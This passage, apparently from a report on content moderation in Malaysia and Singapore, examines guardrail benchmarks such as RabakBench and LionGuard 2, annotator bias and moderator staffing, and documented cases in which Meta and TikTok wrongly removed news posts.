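Malaysian politics has many such words. *Pendatang* ("immigrant") appears in routine reports about undocumented workers, but it is an insult when applied to Malaysian Chinese or Indians. "Balik Tongsan" means "go back to Tangshan", an old name for China, and so tells a person to leave the country. *Kafir* means a non-Muslim, but *kafir harbi* means one whom Muslims may fight, and a Malaysian cleric caused an outcry in 2016 by applying it to an opposition party. *Macai*, roughly "lackey", is an insult that all sides use for party supporters, and calling a Singaporean commenter "IB", for "internet brigade", accuses them of posting for the ruling party.

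A reviewer who reads only a translation misses most of this. In the survey reported in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read Mandarin posts in translation judged their harmfulness differently from people who read the originals.

Moderation systems also have to catch insults that don't use local slang. LionGuard missed a comment that called Malaysians who had turned down Singaporean citizenship "leeches". OpenAI's service and LlamaGuard caught it, presumably because the insult is ordinary English.

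### What local knowledge does not settle

Every Malaysian annotator would understand a post saying "Hak istimewa Melayu patut dikaji semula" ("Malay special rights should be reviewed"), but one may see an ordinary argument about policy and another an attack on the Malays' constitutional position. Better language skills will not settle this disagreement, so the written rule has to decide such cases, and whoever writes it takes a side.

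A majority vote favours the larger group. Foo and Khoo write that their 95 workers reflected Singapore's population, but 89% were Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian, while the resident population is about 74% Chinese, 14% Malay and 9% Indian. Suppose every Indian worker found a joke about Indians hateful and everybody else found it harmless. If three workers were assigned at random, two or more would be Indian only about once in 380 times, so the majority would almost always label the joke harmless.

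Even if the workers matched the population, with 9% of them Indian, the joke would get a "hateful" label only about once in 44 times. To capture the targeted group's view, a developer has to choose annotators according to the target of each post, or keep the minority's labels separate. Foo and Khoo do not break down the disagreements by ethnicity or politics, so their data cannot show how often a minority was outvoted.

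### RabakBench

Chua and colleagues took Singlish comments from local web forums and rewrote some as questions to a chatbot. They also had language models write new examples meant to fool five existing guardrail models, and a person discarded the nonsensical ones. This gave them 1,341 texts. Three language models (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku) then labeled each text yes or no for six kinds of harm, with the majority vote as the final label.

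To choose the three models, the team had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 texts and compared six candidate models with their labels. The test left out one person at a time and checked whether the model agreed with the other five at least as well as that person did. The three chosen models had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 against the human consensus, which is good agreement, but 50 texts is a small sample. If each text had a single safe-or-unsafe label, one more match would raise kappa by at least 0.04, which is the gap between the best and worst of the three.

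GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, following examples that local language professionals had picked or written. Raters gave its Malay 4.09 out of 5 and its Chinese 3.83, both close to the scores for the professionals' reference versions. Its Tamil scored only 2.49, against 3.30 for the reference versions. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original, so if a bad Tamil translation dropped an insult, a guardrail that correctly passed the text would be marked wrong.

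Chua and colleagues ran 13 guardrails on the set. The table shows F1 scores for six of them. The top row shows the calculated score for a program that flags everything.

| F1 on RabakBench | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every text | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI, open) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba, open) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
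| LlamaGuard 4 12B (Meta, open) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B (open) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

Systems with near-zero scores miss almost all the unsafe texts in that language. The high scores are harder to interpret. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flags everything scores higher than the average of every real system. A system can therefore get a high F1 while flagging many harmless texts, so RabakBench provides little evidence about over-removal. Chua and colleagues also used a cutoff of 0.5 for every system that gives a probability, and some might do better with a different cutoff.

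gpt-oss-safeguard did well without any local training data. The model reads a policy as part of its instructions, and the team gave it RabakBench's own rules. A platform could do the same with a rule that exempts news reports.

### LionGuard 2

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) use an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They then train a tiny classifier on those numbers, and the training takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor. A developer with labelled examples could therefore update the classifier as soon as new slang appears.

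The training set has 26,207 texts, and 78% of them are comments from Singaporean forums. The three language models that labelled RabakBench also labelled these texts, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. Training on the Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English safety data alone and 81.5 for both together.

The team compared LionGuard 2 with six general systems on RabakBench. Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

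| F1 | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench: LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| RabakBench: best general system | 69.6 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Native speakers' cases: LionGuard 2 | – | 85.0 | 81.4 | 41.1 |
| Native speakers' cases: best general system | – | 82.6 | 73.1 | 62.9 |

LionGuard 2 had an advantage on RabakBench because the models used to train it also produced the benchmark's labels. The native speakers labelled their own cases, and these are a fairer test. On them, LionGuard 2 leads by 2 points in Chinese, down from 18 on RabakBench, and by 8 points in Malay, up from 4. General models have also improved. Qwen3Guard, which was not in this comparison, beats LionGuard 2 on RabakBench in both Malay and Tamil.

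LionGuard 2's weak point is Tamil, which appeared in its training data only as the occasional word in mixed Singlish. It judged 44 of the native speakers' 108 Tamil cases correctly, while flagging every case would have got 72 right. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to its training data cut that to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the toxicity or missed the context. For Malaysian Tamil, there seems to be no easy substitute for text written by Tamil speakers.

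LionGuard 2 has a strong overall score but is weak on threats. It scored 40.0 on RabakBench's physical violence category, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's service. It also labelled about 10% of the Singlish texts "unsafe" without identifying a particular kind of harm, so a newsroom whose content was removed on that basis would have no rule to appeal against.

### When models do the labelling

Models are much cheaper than human annotators. Foo and Khoo's workers earned S$0.20 per text, so three human labels for each of the 138,000 comments would have cost about S$83,000. The three models would cost about US$1,900 at the prices the paper gives for a sample text. Foo and Khoo also argue that model labels can be more accurate and consistent, because people understand toxicity differently and are hard to align. When all three workers agreed and all three models agreed, the workers and models gave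 the same answer on whether a text was safe 94.1% of the time. But that comparison covers only the easiest texts, which are fewer than a third of the total.

Three models are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash often make the same mistake. Their results in the functional tests imply that both misclassified at least 87% of the Singlish denunciations quoting hate speech, and their two votes are enough for a majority. RabakBench's instructions are longer and define hateful text as *purposefully* targeting a group, which may help, but they contain no exception for quoting or reporting.

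Instructions can also cause labelling errors. Chua and colleagues criticise guardrails for treating the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as a serious sign of self-harm, when Singaporeans say it out of frustration. But their labelling instructions give "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts. If the labelling models followed the instructions, RabakBench penalises a guardrail that correctly treats such a phrase as frustration.

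RabakBench consists of forum comments, chatbot questions and invented attacks, and no part of it tests moderation of news. The instructions for writing the attacks suggest a news article as one possible form, but Chua and colleagues do not say whether any attacks took that form. They also left out of the scoring the categories that some guardrails have for elections or politically sensitive topics.

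Where politics does appear, it tends to count as a warning sign. To find enough unsafe comments for LionGuard, Foo and Khoo took whole threads that contained words from a list. Besides slurs, the list includes "presidential election", the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir and Halimah, a former president of Singapore. One English benchmark used to test LionGuard 2 has a category for politics and controversial topics, which Tan and colleagues counted as misconduct. A classifier could learn from such material to associate political names with abuse, though neither team tested for this.

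### How many reviewers each language gets

Platforms also need local readers to review doubtful posts after a model is trained. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators that six companies declared for each language under EU law in 2023 and 2024. For X and YouTube, it estimates how much people post in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 55% as many moderators per post as English on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times more common, according to The Media Leader, a trade publication.

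These gaps affect how much hate people see. Tonneau and colleagues simulated human review of ranked tweets and found that the number of moderators Twitter reported would prevent only 24.5% of exposure to hate on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

Malaysia and Singapore have no such figures. EU law does not require companies to count the moderators who review Malay or Tamil posts for users in South-East Asia, and there is no public count of Meta's reviewers for Malaysian posts. The available figures are for layoffs. TikTok laid off hundreds of people in Malaysia in October 2024 as it shifted moderation towards AI, and cut jobs in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025, according to The Straits Times. An employee told AsiaOne that about 20 trust and safety jobs were cut in Singapore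 in the July 2026 round (*TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring*, 2026). If only a handful of TikTok's reviewers read Tamil, even a small cut could leave the company with none.

### Should software replace the reviewers?

There are good reasons to let software do more. People who review violent or sexual material all day can suffer lasting psychological harm, and nobody has to look at the posts that software settles. Software also works in seconds, which matters when a call to attack a temple is spreading. A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time, whereas Foo and Khoo's workers disagreed on almost half the comments. Those workers were labelling about 160 texts an hour, and tired reviewers at that pace will make mistakes too.

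Consistency helps only if the standard is right. A classifier that treats every mention of "ceca" as a slur makes mistakes in every queue rather than just one reviewer's. Reviewers are also the most likely to notice that a word has changed its meaning. "Ceca", the initials of a trade pact, became a slur within a few years, and a model trained before then would not reflect the change. Some of the moderators whom TikTok dismissed in Britain are fighting the decision, Elton reports.

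Tonneau and colleagues reject full automation because they conclude that it would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. About half of the hateful tweets in their tests were among the 3.2% that scored highest, so they would let software choose which posts people review. Several trained reviewers would then judge each doubtful post independently. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, describes a similar division of labour but warns that in practice it does not always give reviewers the promised extra time for difficult cases.

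Independent review by several people is expensive in a country where posts mix languages. For the temple caption, a platform would need reviewers from more than one community who each read Malay, English and Chinese. A company that still employs such people can save money by letting software handle spam and nudity, where context matters less, and keeping its few multilingual reviewers for politics, race and religion.

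## Why news reports are removed as if they were violations

A reviewer who reads all three languages in the temple caption still has to decide whether the portal is reporting a call to attack a temple or joining in. The words alone don't show which, because an accurate report of a threat repeats the threat. Similarly, a story about a drug raid shows the drugs, and a story about a banned group has to name it. A classifier that scores posts mainly on what they contain will give the report and the violation similar scores.

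Known removals of news in Malaysia, Singapore and India had four main triggers: the name of a banned group, a crime described in the story, a photo that resembles prohibited goods, and suspicion of the account. Some removals followed the platform's rules. In most of the others, it is unclear whether software or a person made the mistake.

### Reporting and endorsing

To endorse a statement is to stand behind it, and to report it is to say that somebody else made it. Three invented Malay headlines about Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister, and the Palestinian movement Hamas show how close the two can come:

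- "Hidup Hamas!" ("Long live Hamas!") endorses the group.
- "Anwar bertemu pemimpin Hamas di Qatar" ("Anwar meets Hamas leader in Qatar") reports an event.
- "Anwar: Hubungan saya dengan pemimpin politik Hamas baik" ("Anwar: My relations with Hamas's political leaders are good") reports a favourable statement.

The last headline is the hardest to classify because it contains a favorable remark about a banned group, and only the name and colon at the start show that the remark isn't the newspaper's own. In the functional tests, o3-mini often missed much clearer signals.

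In 2022 Meta's rule on dangerous organisations let people report on terrorist groups, condemn them or discuss them neutrally. It banned "praise", which meant speaking positively about these groups, giving them a sense of achievement, justifying their crimes or siding with their ideology. But users had to make their intention clear, and Meta removed posts whose intention was ambiguous, according to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022). The Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to rule on appeals against its decisions.

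Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces bias and keeps the policy workable at scale. This argument has some merit, since reviewers who guess at motives may judge a newspaper they dislike more harshly. But the default works badly for news, because reporters learn to keep their opinions out of their stories. A well-written report of a banned group's announcement therefore contains no sign of what the writer thinks of it, and under Meta's rule, reviewers could see that neutrality as ambiguity.

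Other rules ban the material itself, whatever the purpose of the post. TikTok does not allow clips or images of child sexual abuse, and it makes no exception for news, because circulating the images harms the victim again. A newspaper that shows such a clip breaks the rule even if its report is accurate and condemns the crime. Better software would still remove that post, but it could leave up a headline about Hamas.

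News exceptions are also easy to exploit. A supporter of a banned group can put a headline on the group's communiqué and call their account a news portal. Platforms therefore can't exempt everything that looks like journalism and have to judge either the account or the text.

### A banned group's name

In January 2022 a large Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for girls and women would reopen that March. A reader clicked "report post" but didn't finish the complaint. The click triggered a classifier, which rated the post a possible violation and sent it for human review. The same day, an Urdu-speaking reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Meta restored the post on 25 February, about five weeks later, after the Oversight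 Board selected the case.

The Board could see how the reviewers had reached their decision. Although the schools did not open as promised, the announcement was good news at the time, so any accurate report of it made the Taliban look a little better. Meta's internal guidance gave content that "seeks to make others think more positively" about a banned group as an example of praise. During the case, Meta told the Board that its policy allowed reports in which somebody praises such a group. Meta could not explain why two reviewers had missed this, because reviewers record which rule a post broke but not their reasons. The Board advised Meta to delete the example from the guidance and tell reviewers that news reports may contain positive statements.

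Software chose this post for review, but reviewers who could read the language made both wrong decisions. If Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, as The Decoder reported, the models can repeat such errors in later cases.

Malaysia's government deals openly with Hamas, which Meta lists as a dangerous organisation. On 13 May 2024 Anwar met the group's leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in Qatar. Facebook removed reports of the meeting by the news site Malaysiakini and the Malay-language newspaper Sinar Harian, and cited the rule on dangerous organisations to Malaysiakini, according to Malaysiakini's *Meta restores 'PM meets Hamas' FB posts removed 'in error'*. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil said Meta's stated reason was the sharing of symbols of dangerous associations, and that he had found none in the posts.

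News reports differ on whether Facebook removed two posts or three. Fahmi counted three outlets, and SAYS's *Meta Removes & Then Restores 3 News Posts* repeats his figure. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *Meta restores Facebook posts by Malaysian media on PM Anwar's meeting*, the third outlet, Malaysia Gazette, had instead lost its whole Facebook account a month earlier, after posting about Palestine. Meta told Reuters it had removed two posts in error and restored them. Malaysia Gazette said Facebook had also reactivated its account on appeal.

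Meta did not say whether software or a person had made the error, and Reuters added only that the company uses both. Automatic matching is a plausible cause. "Hamas" is spelled the same in Malay and English, and Meta's rule covers listed groups and their leaders. Software could have flagged the posts by recognising a name or Haniyeh's face, without interpreting the text.

A global list also puts local newsrooms at risk of having their coverage removed. The meeting was part of the prime minister's official visit, and no Malaysian newspaper could cover it without naming a group on Meta's list. Politicians face the same risk. In October 2023 Meta took down posts on Anwar's own accounts about his speech at a rally for Palestinians, then restored them after the government asked for an explanation.

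### A crime in the story

The largest Malaysian case began with the alleged sexual assault of a young girl at a mosque in Batang Kali, Selangor, on 21 February 2025. Several outlets posted partly pixelated CCTV footage of it on TikTok, according to SoyaCincau (2025), a Malaysian technology site. Fahmi told parliament that TikTok then banned 23 accounts over their coverage, 18 of them belonging to media organisations (Free Malaysia Today, *TikTok bans 23 accounts over coverage of alleged sexual assault at mosque*). One of the banned accounts belonged to Bernama, the national news agency.

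Fahmi blamed TikTok's AI, which he said can "go too far" and fail to tell a news organisation's report from an ordinary user's post, according to Bernama's *MCMC IN CONTACT WITH TIKTOK OVER BLOCKING OF 18 MEDIA ORGANISATION ACCOUNTS* (2025). Bernama's chief executive said the agency was only reporting an incident and the content was not sensitive. Fahmi also said the outlets had no such trouble on other platforms, SoyaCincau reported. According to The Star's *Fahmi*, he said TikTok had told the government it would use more AI moderation.

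TikTok (2025) gave a different explanation in its statement of 26 February. It said it had removed the accounts of "several Malaysian publishers" because they shared images of the alleged assault, and that it does not allow recordings, clips or images of child sexual abuse. TikTok mentioned neither AI nor a mistake. SoyaCincau describes the rule as covering any clip or screenshot from the original material, even without nudity, so pixelating the footage would not have made it acceptable.

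If TikTok's account is right, the posts broke the rule and removing them was not over-removal. Even a model that recognised them as news would have had to remove the clip. Fahmi's evidence doesn't contradict this, because other platforms may have laxer rules or slower enforcement. SoyaCincau also cites guidance from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, against publishing images that could put a child at risk, even with the child's identity obscured. The stronger objection is to the bans. Fahmi called them too harsh, and a ban removes every other story on the account along with the offending clip.

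Some of the bans may still have been errors. TikTok spoke of "several" publishers, and nobody has shown that all 18 media accounts carried the footage. Free Malaysia Today's *More TikTok accounts banned over sexual assault case?* (2025) found that outlets had lost sub-accounts too. One that later returned, FMT Lifestyle, is unlikely to have carried footage of an assault. Perhaps TikTok extended the bans from main accounts to related ones.

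Software probably found the clips, though TikTok has not said so for this case. TikTok has told Singapore's media regulator that automated technology first reviews every video. One common technique is to store a digital fingerprint of a known clip and compare every upload with it. This can find copies within minutes, but the fingerprint doesn't record who posted the clip or why. TikTok restored the accounts and then took them down again, according to Fahmi in Marketing-Interactive's *TikTok must comply with MY laws for content moderation, says Fahmi Fadzil*. Fingerprinting could explain this, because an automatic check would have found the footage a second time if it was still on the accounts.

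By 5 March, at least 11 of the 23 accounts were back. Marketing-Interactive's *At least 16 of the 23 banned TikTok accounts in MY restored* lists 15 different accounts, because it counts Sinar Harian twice. Like most of the Malaysian coverage, it attributes the bans to AI, but the only named source for that claim is the minister.

In an English-language case from April 2026, TikTok removed a video in which a staff member at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, explained how to avoid misinformation about the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited "violent and criminal behaviour" and told the charity that automated systems had identified the violation, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). TikTok rejected an appeal, then reinstated the video after the charity wrote about it, and called the removal a moderation error.

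Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes. That guess is reasonable, because no one can give advice on war footage without mentioning war. Unlike the Batang Kali posts, the video contained nothing that TikTok prohibits. The following month, TikTok also reinstated a migration video by the British party Reform UK, saying it had removed or restricted the video in error (Partridge, 2026, *TikTok reinstates Reform UK migration video after posts removed 'in error'*). TikTok did not mention software in its explanation.

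### Pictures of pills

Between November 2024 and May 2025, a Chinese-language newspaper in Malaysia posted six stories about medicine policy on Facebook. Three had a photo of unidentified pills under headlines about Malaysian drug prices, such as official spot checks on clinics. A fourth showed pills with a US dollar bill, above news that China would exempt some imports, including medicines, from customs duties. The other two showed the weight-loss drugs Saxenda and Wegovy, with headlines about American insurance cover and drug prices.

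Meta removed all six posts under its rule on restricted goods and services and took the newspaper's page offline. The page's administrator appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the cases, Meta decided that all six removals were errors, restored the posts and the page, and cancelled the strikes. The Board published its decision, *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026), on 29 January 2026.

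The rule prohibits attempts to buy, sell or trade prescription drugs. It also prohibits asking for them, but allows posts that discuss their affordability, accessibility or efficacy in a medical context. Meta told the Board that it permits news about prescription drugs as long as the post does not promote buying, selling, trading or requesting them. The rule therefore allows a story about spot checks on clinics.

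A person or program could mistake these news stories for illegal pharmacies' advertisements, which typically show pills, a price and perhaps some money, as the stories did. The wording overlaps too, since a headline such as "药品降价" ("Medicine prices cut") could come from a newspaper or a shop. To tell them apart, a reader has to notice that the news post offers nothing for sale and gives no way to order.

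Meta's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026) says only that the company took the posts down "upon initial review". The decision does not specify whether software or a person removed them, or when. Meta may have removed the posts one at a time as they appeared, repeating the same mistake for six months, or it may have removed them together, possibly in one sweep of the page's archive.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often it removes news reports under this rule. After an earlier case about the drug Adderall, the Board asked Meta to check regularly how accurately its reviewers apply the rule. Meta answered that it already collects data on removals and restorations. As the Board points out, such data don't measure reviewers' errors, because wrong removals that nobody appeals aren't counted as restorations.

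Platforms often seem to remove Malaysian news posts because of their pictures. In December 2026 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said she had received many complaints from media organisations about posts that platforms had deleted because they considered the pictures sensitive. Examples included reports on accidents and children, according to Astro Awani's *Sekatan akaun Threads, Instagram Fadhlina dipercayai kesilapan teknikal Meta* (2026), which carries a Bernama report. Some accounts were unusable for a week. Teo gave no figures and named no outlets, and some of the pictures may have broken the rules, as TikTok says of the Batang Kali footage.

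Teo also said that platforms sometimes act on old articles, in one case from six years earlier. A reviewer would rarely come across a story that old unless somebody reported it, so the platform may be running new software over old posts. A newspaper that publishes 50 posts a day has about 110,000 posts from the past six years. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, roughly the ceiling that Meta gives for all its content, a single pass over that archive would wrongly remove about 110 stories, and the resulting strikes could close the newspaper's page.

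### Accounts flagged for their behaviour

Some actions target the account itself. On 30 September 2025 Malaysiakini published an investigation into at least 263 Facebook accounts that it said were artificially boosting support for Anwar on his page. Suspension notices began to arrive less than two hours later, at about 5.40pm, according to Malaysiakini's *Meta suspends Mkini's accounts following exposé on 'cybertroopers'* (2025). Facebook suspended Malaysiakini's English page, the pages of its video arm KiniTV and the personal account of at least one administrator.

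Meta's notice to Malaysiakini indicated that the violation was detected automatically: "Our technology found that your page does not comply with our community standards". The Star's *Malaysiakini alleges its Meta accounts suspended amid controversial report* (2025) quotes the notice and says Meta cited its cybersecurity rule, which bans phishing and accessing other people's accounts without permission. Malaysiakini said it had used only public information, and it had sent Meta a 12-page document on the cybertrooper network before publication, according to The Rakyat Post's *Meta Suspends Malaysiakini Facebook Accounts After Cybertrooper Exposé*. The pages were soon restored.

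The official explanations conflict. On 1 October Fahmi told reporters that Meta had confirmed to him that it had not taken down any pages, including Malaysiakini's (Malay Mail, 2025). He also said that neither his ministry nor the MCMC, the internet regulator, had filed a complaint about the pages. Malaysiakini's *Mkini's FB pages were suspended due to 'technical issue', Meta claims* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson told the portal by e-mail on 6 October that "a technical issue" had temporarily disabled some Facebook pages. The e-mail confirms the suspension, so the denial Fahmi passed on was wrong.

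A case in Singapore counts against the obvious suspicion, raised by the timing, that Facebook was retaliating. Facebook blocked the page of Wake Up Singapore, an alternative news site with 181,000 followers, on 26 September, four days before Malaysiakini published. It cited the same cybersecurity rule, restored the page on 3 October and blamed the same kind of technical issue, according to Lee in *Wake up Singapore Facebook page restored after week-long suspension by Meta*. The site's founder said he had done no hacking or phishing and still didn't know what the alleged breach was. A fault that was already disabling pages in the region would explain both suspensions, and the timing of Malaysiakini's would be a coincidence.

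Another possibility is that hostile users reported Malaysiakini's page in large numbers. The people behind the 263 accounts would have had a motive, and the Taliban case shows that a single click can trigger a classifier, but there is no evidence that this happened in Malaysia. A similar suspicion arose in Solomon Islands in July 2024, when Facebook blocked scores of posts by the newsroom In-Depth Solomons as spam for several hours. Meta blamed a technical error, but an expert thought users had probably reported the posts as spam, according to OCCRP (2024), an international network of investigative newsrooms.

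The latest Malaysian case may have nothing to do with content. In early December 2026 Meta restricted the Instagram and Threads accounts of the education minister, Fadhlina Sidek. Teo suggested that software for detecting breaches of community guidelines had misfired. She said "I believe it's a mistake by AI", but added that she didn't have the full details, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026).

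The reason Meta gave the minister doesn't fit this theory well. A screenshot of its e-mail cites a breach of the terms of Meta Verified, the company's paid subscription for verified accounts, according to Astro Awani's *Akaun Instagram, Threads Fadhlina dikenakan sekatan Meta* (2026). Those terms are separate from the rules on what people may post. Software may well have made that decision too, but how well a model understands Malay would hardly affect it. Her office was still trying to get the accounts back on 6 December, when Malaysiakini's *Meta AI error could have caused blockage of Fadhlina's social media accounts* (2026) appeared.

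Politicians had run into similar problems before. Lim Yi Wei, a Malaysian state assembly member, wrote that Meta suspended her accounts in June 2025, restored them on the morning of 24 June and suspended them again at 2pm. The accounts were restored after she sent proof of identity. This also suggests that the suspensions came from an automatic identity check rather than a review of her posts.

### When Meta itself blamed AI

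In August 2026, Facebook posts by news outlets disappeared in the Indian state of Kerala, including posts critical of the chief minister, V. D. Satheesan. The opposition accused him of having them removed. Meta told the state's cyber police that a technical error during an update of its AI software was the cause, that nobody had directed the removals, and that posts had also disappeared in several other states. Meta restored all the posts, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Facebook posts disappear across states, Meta attributes removals to technical error* (2026).

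After that explanation, the Malayalam newspaper Siraj reported under the headline *'സാങ്കേതിക പിഴവല്ല'* ("Not a technical error") that Meta had confirmed withdrawing the stories because of a complaint. Meta also said that neither the chief minister nor the state government had asked for the removals, according to Madhyamam's *വാർത്താകാർഡുകൾ നീക്കം ചെയ്യൽ* (2026). Both statements could be true if the complaint came from somebody else. A complaint could also be consistent with a technical error if it sent the posts to faulty software. But Meta has not publicly explained how these statements fit together.

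Three weeks later Meta removed posts from the chief minister's own office, then restored them and again cited a technical error, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), another Malayalam newspaper. This makes it less likely that he controlled the removals, though the two incidents may have had different causes.

"Technical error" can describe two different failures. A classifier may work as designed but misclassify a news report, which calls for better training data or a clearer rule. Or an update may break something and cause the system to act on posts or pages it would normally leave alone, which calls for testing updates before release. Meta's explanation for Kerala suggests the second kind of failure, but the phrase it used for Malaysia and Singapore could mean either.

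Some news reports disappear for other reasons, such as an official restriction. The Vibes' *Teo demands transparency after Facebook restriction imposed on news portal* (2026) reports that Teo asked the MCMC to explain after The Coverage Media's Facebook page became inaccessible in Malaysia in June 2026.

### How far language explains the cases

The table sets the language of each case beside the stated rule and the evidence for an automatic cause.

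| Case | Language | Rule cited | Who says the cause was automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban announcement, Facebook, 2022 | Urdu | Praise of a dangerous organisation | Software flagged the post, but two people decided |
| Anwar and Hamas, Facebook, 2024 | Malay (Sinar Harian); not reported for Malaysiakini | Dangerous organisations | Nobody |
| Batang Kali, TikTok, 2025 | Malay- and English-language outlets | Child abuse images | The minister, but not TikTok |
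| Medicine stories, Facebook, 2024–25 | Chinese | Restricted goods | Nobody |
| Malaysiakini, Facebook, 2025 | English page and KiniTV | Cybersecurity | Meta's notice |
| Wake Up Singapore, Facebook, 2025 | English | Cybersecurity | Meta cites a "technical issue" |
| Full Fact, TikTok, 2026 | English | Violent and criminal behaviour | TikTok |
| Kerala news, Facebook, 2026 | Mainly Malayalam | Not reported | Meta, though one newspaper disputes it |
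| Education minister, Instagram and Threads, 2026 | Not relevant | Meta Verified terms | The deputy minister, as a guess |

Platforms make these mistakes on English posts too, and even when reviewers can read the language, so weak language skills are unlikely to be the main cause. TikTok wrongly removed an English video by Full Fact. It also banned the English-language outlets Malay Mail and Sinar Daily, along with the Malay-language outlets Harian Metro and Kosmo. Facebook suspended Malaysiakini's English page but not its Malay page. In the Taliban case, two Urdu speakers misjudged an Urdu post.

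The posts' subjects and images explain more of the removals than their language does. The Hamas and Taliban stories had to name groups on Meta's list, the Batang Kali coverage included prohibited footage, and the medicine stories showed pills. Someone who could read none of the languages could still have guessed which posts were at risk from the pictures and proper names.

Language may have played a part in the medicine case, since a system that read Chinese badly would have missed that the headline was about official spot checks and had to rely on the photo. But Chinese is one of the languages that models handle best, and a system that gives too much weight to pictures would make the same mistake in English. Separating these explanations would require checking whether Facebook also removed the same stories, with similar photos, when English-language newspapers in Malaysia ran them, and nobody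 has made that comparison.

None of these posts is known to have mixed languages, so the evidence that code-switching leads to wrongful removals comes from experiments rather than documented removals of news stories. The lack of documented cases is a poor guide to how often such removals happen. The public learned of the cases above because the outlets were prominent, a minister complained or the Oversight Board picked the appeal. A small portal that posts in romanised Tamil and Malay is much less likely to get such attention, and it may never learn why its story disappeared.

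Language and subject can also combine to get a post removed. In the paired experiment, most of the harmless texts that mixing languages pushed over the upper threshold were already borderline in English. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.80 or more, and mixing languages adds 0.05 to every score. A recipe that scores 0.02 in English rises to 0.07 and stays up, while a court report that scores 0.77 rises to 0.82 and is removed. An editor who saw the platform remove crime stories but not recipes would blame the subject, even though the same court report would have stayed up in English.

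## Penalties, appeals and extra checks for news accounts

In March 2026 Newbury Today, a local news site in England, posted a story on Facebook about a motorist sentenced for drug-driving, with a stock photo of a man smoking a cannabis joint. Facebook removed the post, saying it might sell or promote illegal drugs. The editor conceded that the photo was a poor choice, but the story was about a man punished for using drugs. For almost two months afterwards, the site could not reach new people on Facebook or earn money from its posts there (Tobitt, 2026, *Facebook restricts local newspaper for publishing drug-driver court report*). Facebook rejected an appeal, and the Oversight Board did not reply when the site contacted it.

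### From one post to a closed page

A removal can do lasting damage because Meta counts strikes against an account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the strike system for personal accounts. The first strike usually brings only a warning. After later strikes, users can lose access to live video or a place in recommendations, and on Facebook they can be suspended for increasingly long periods. Meta permanently closes accounts that collect enough strikes, and it can do so immediately for a few violations, such as posting child abuse material. Strikes expire after a year. Two Meta pages conflict on whether a 30-day posting ban can follow five strikes or ten.

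News outlets mostly use Facebook pages, which Meta judges by separate, confidential criteria. A page that keeps breaking the rules can disappear from recommendations, lose reach and income, and finally be taken down ("unpublished"). The outlet then loses its archive and followers along with the offending post.

Counting strikes puts newsrooms that post often at a disadvantage. A newspaper that publishes 50 posts a day publishes about 18,000 a year. If Facebook wrongly removed 0.1% of them and each removal brought a strike, the paper would have about 18 live strikes at any time, well above both published figures for a 30-day ban. A portal with five posts a day and the same error rate would have about two, too few for a 30-day ban.

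Meta generally counts several removals within a short time as one strike against a page. It also gives no strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for severe violations in posts more than four years old. If these age limits apply to pages, a sweep through a newspaper's old articles could remove many stories but would rarely close its page.

### A Somali page closed by one reviewer

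Facebook can also close a page without counting strikes if a reviewer decides that the page itself breaks a rule, for example through its name or cover photo. One reviewer can make that decision alone, as happened to a freelance news page in Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (30 October 2025) describes the case of the page, which published in Somali and had about 90,000 followers.

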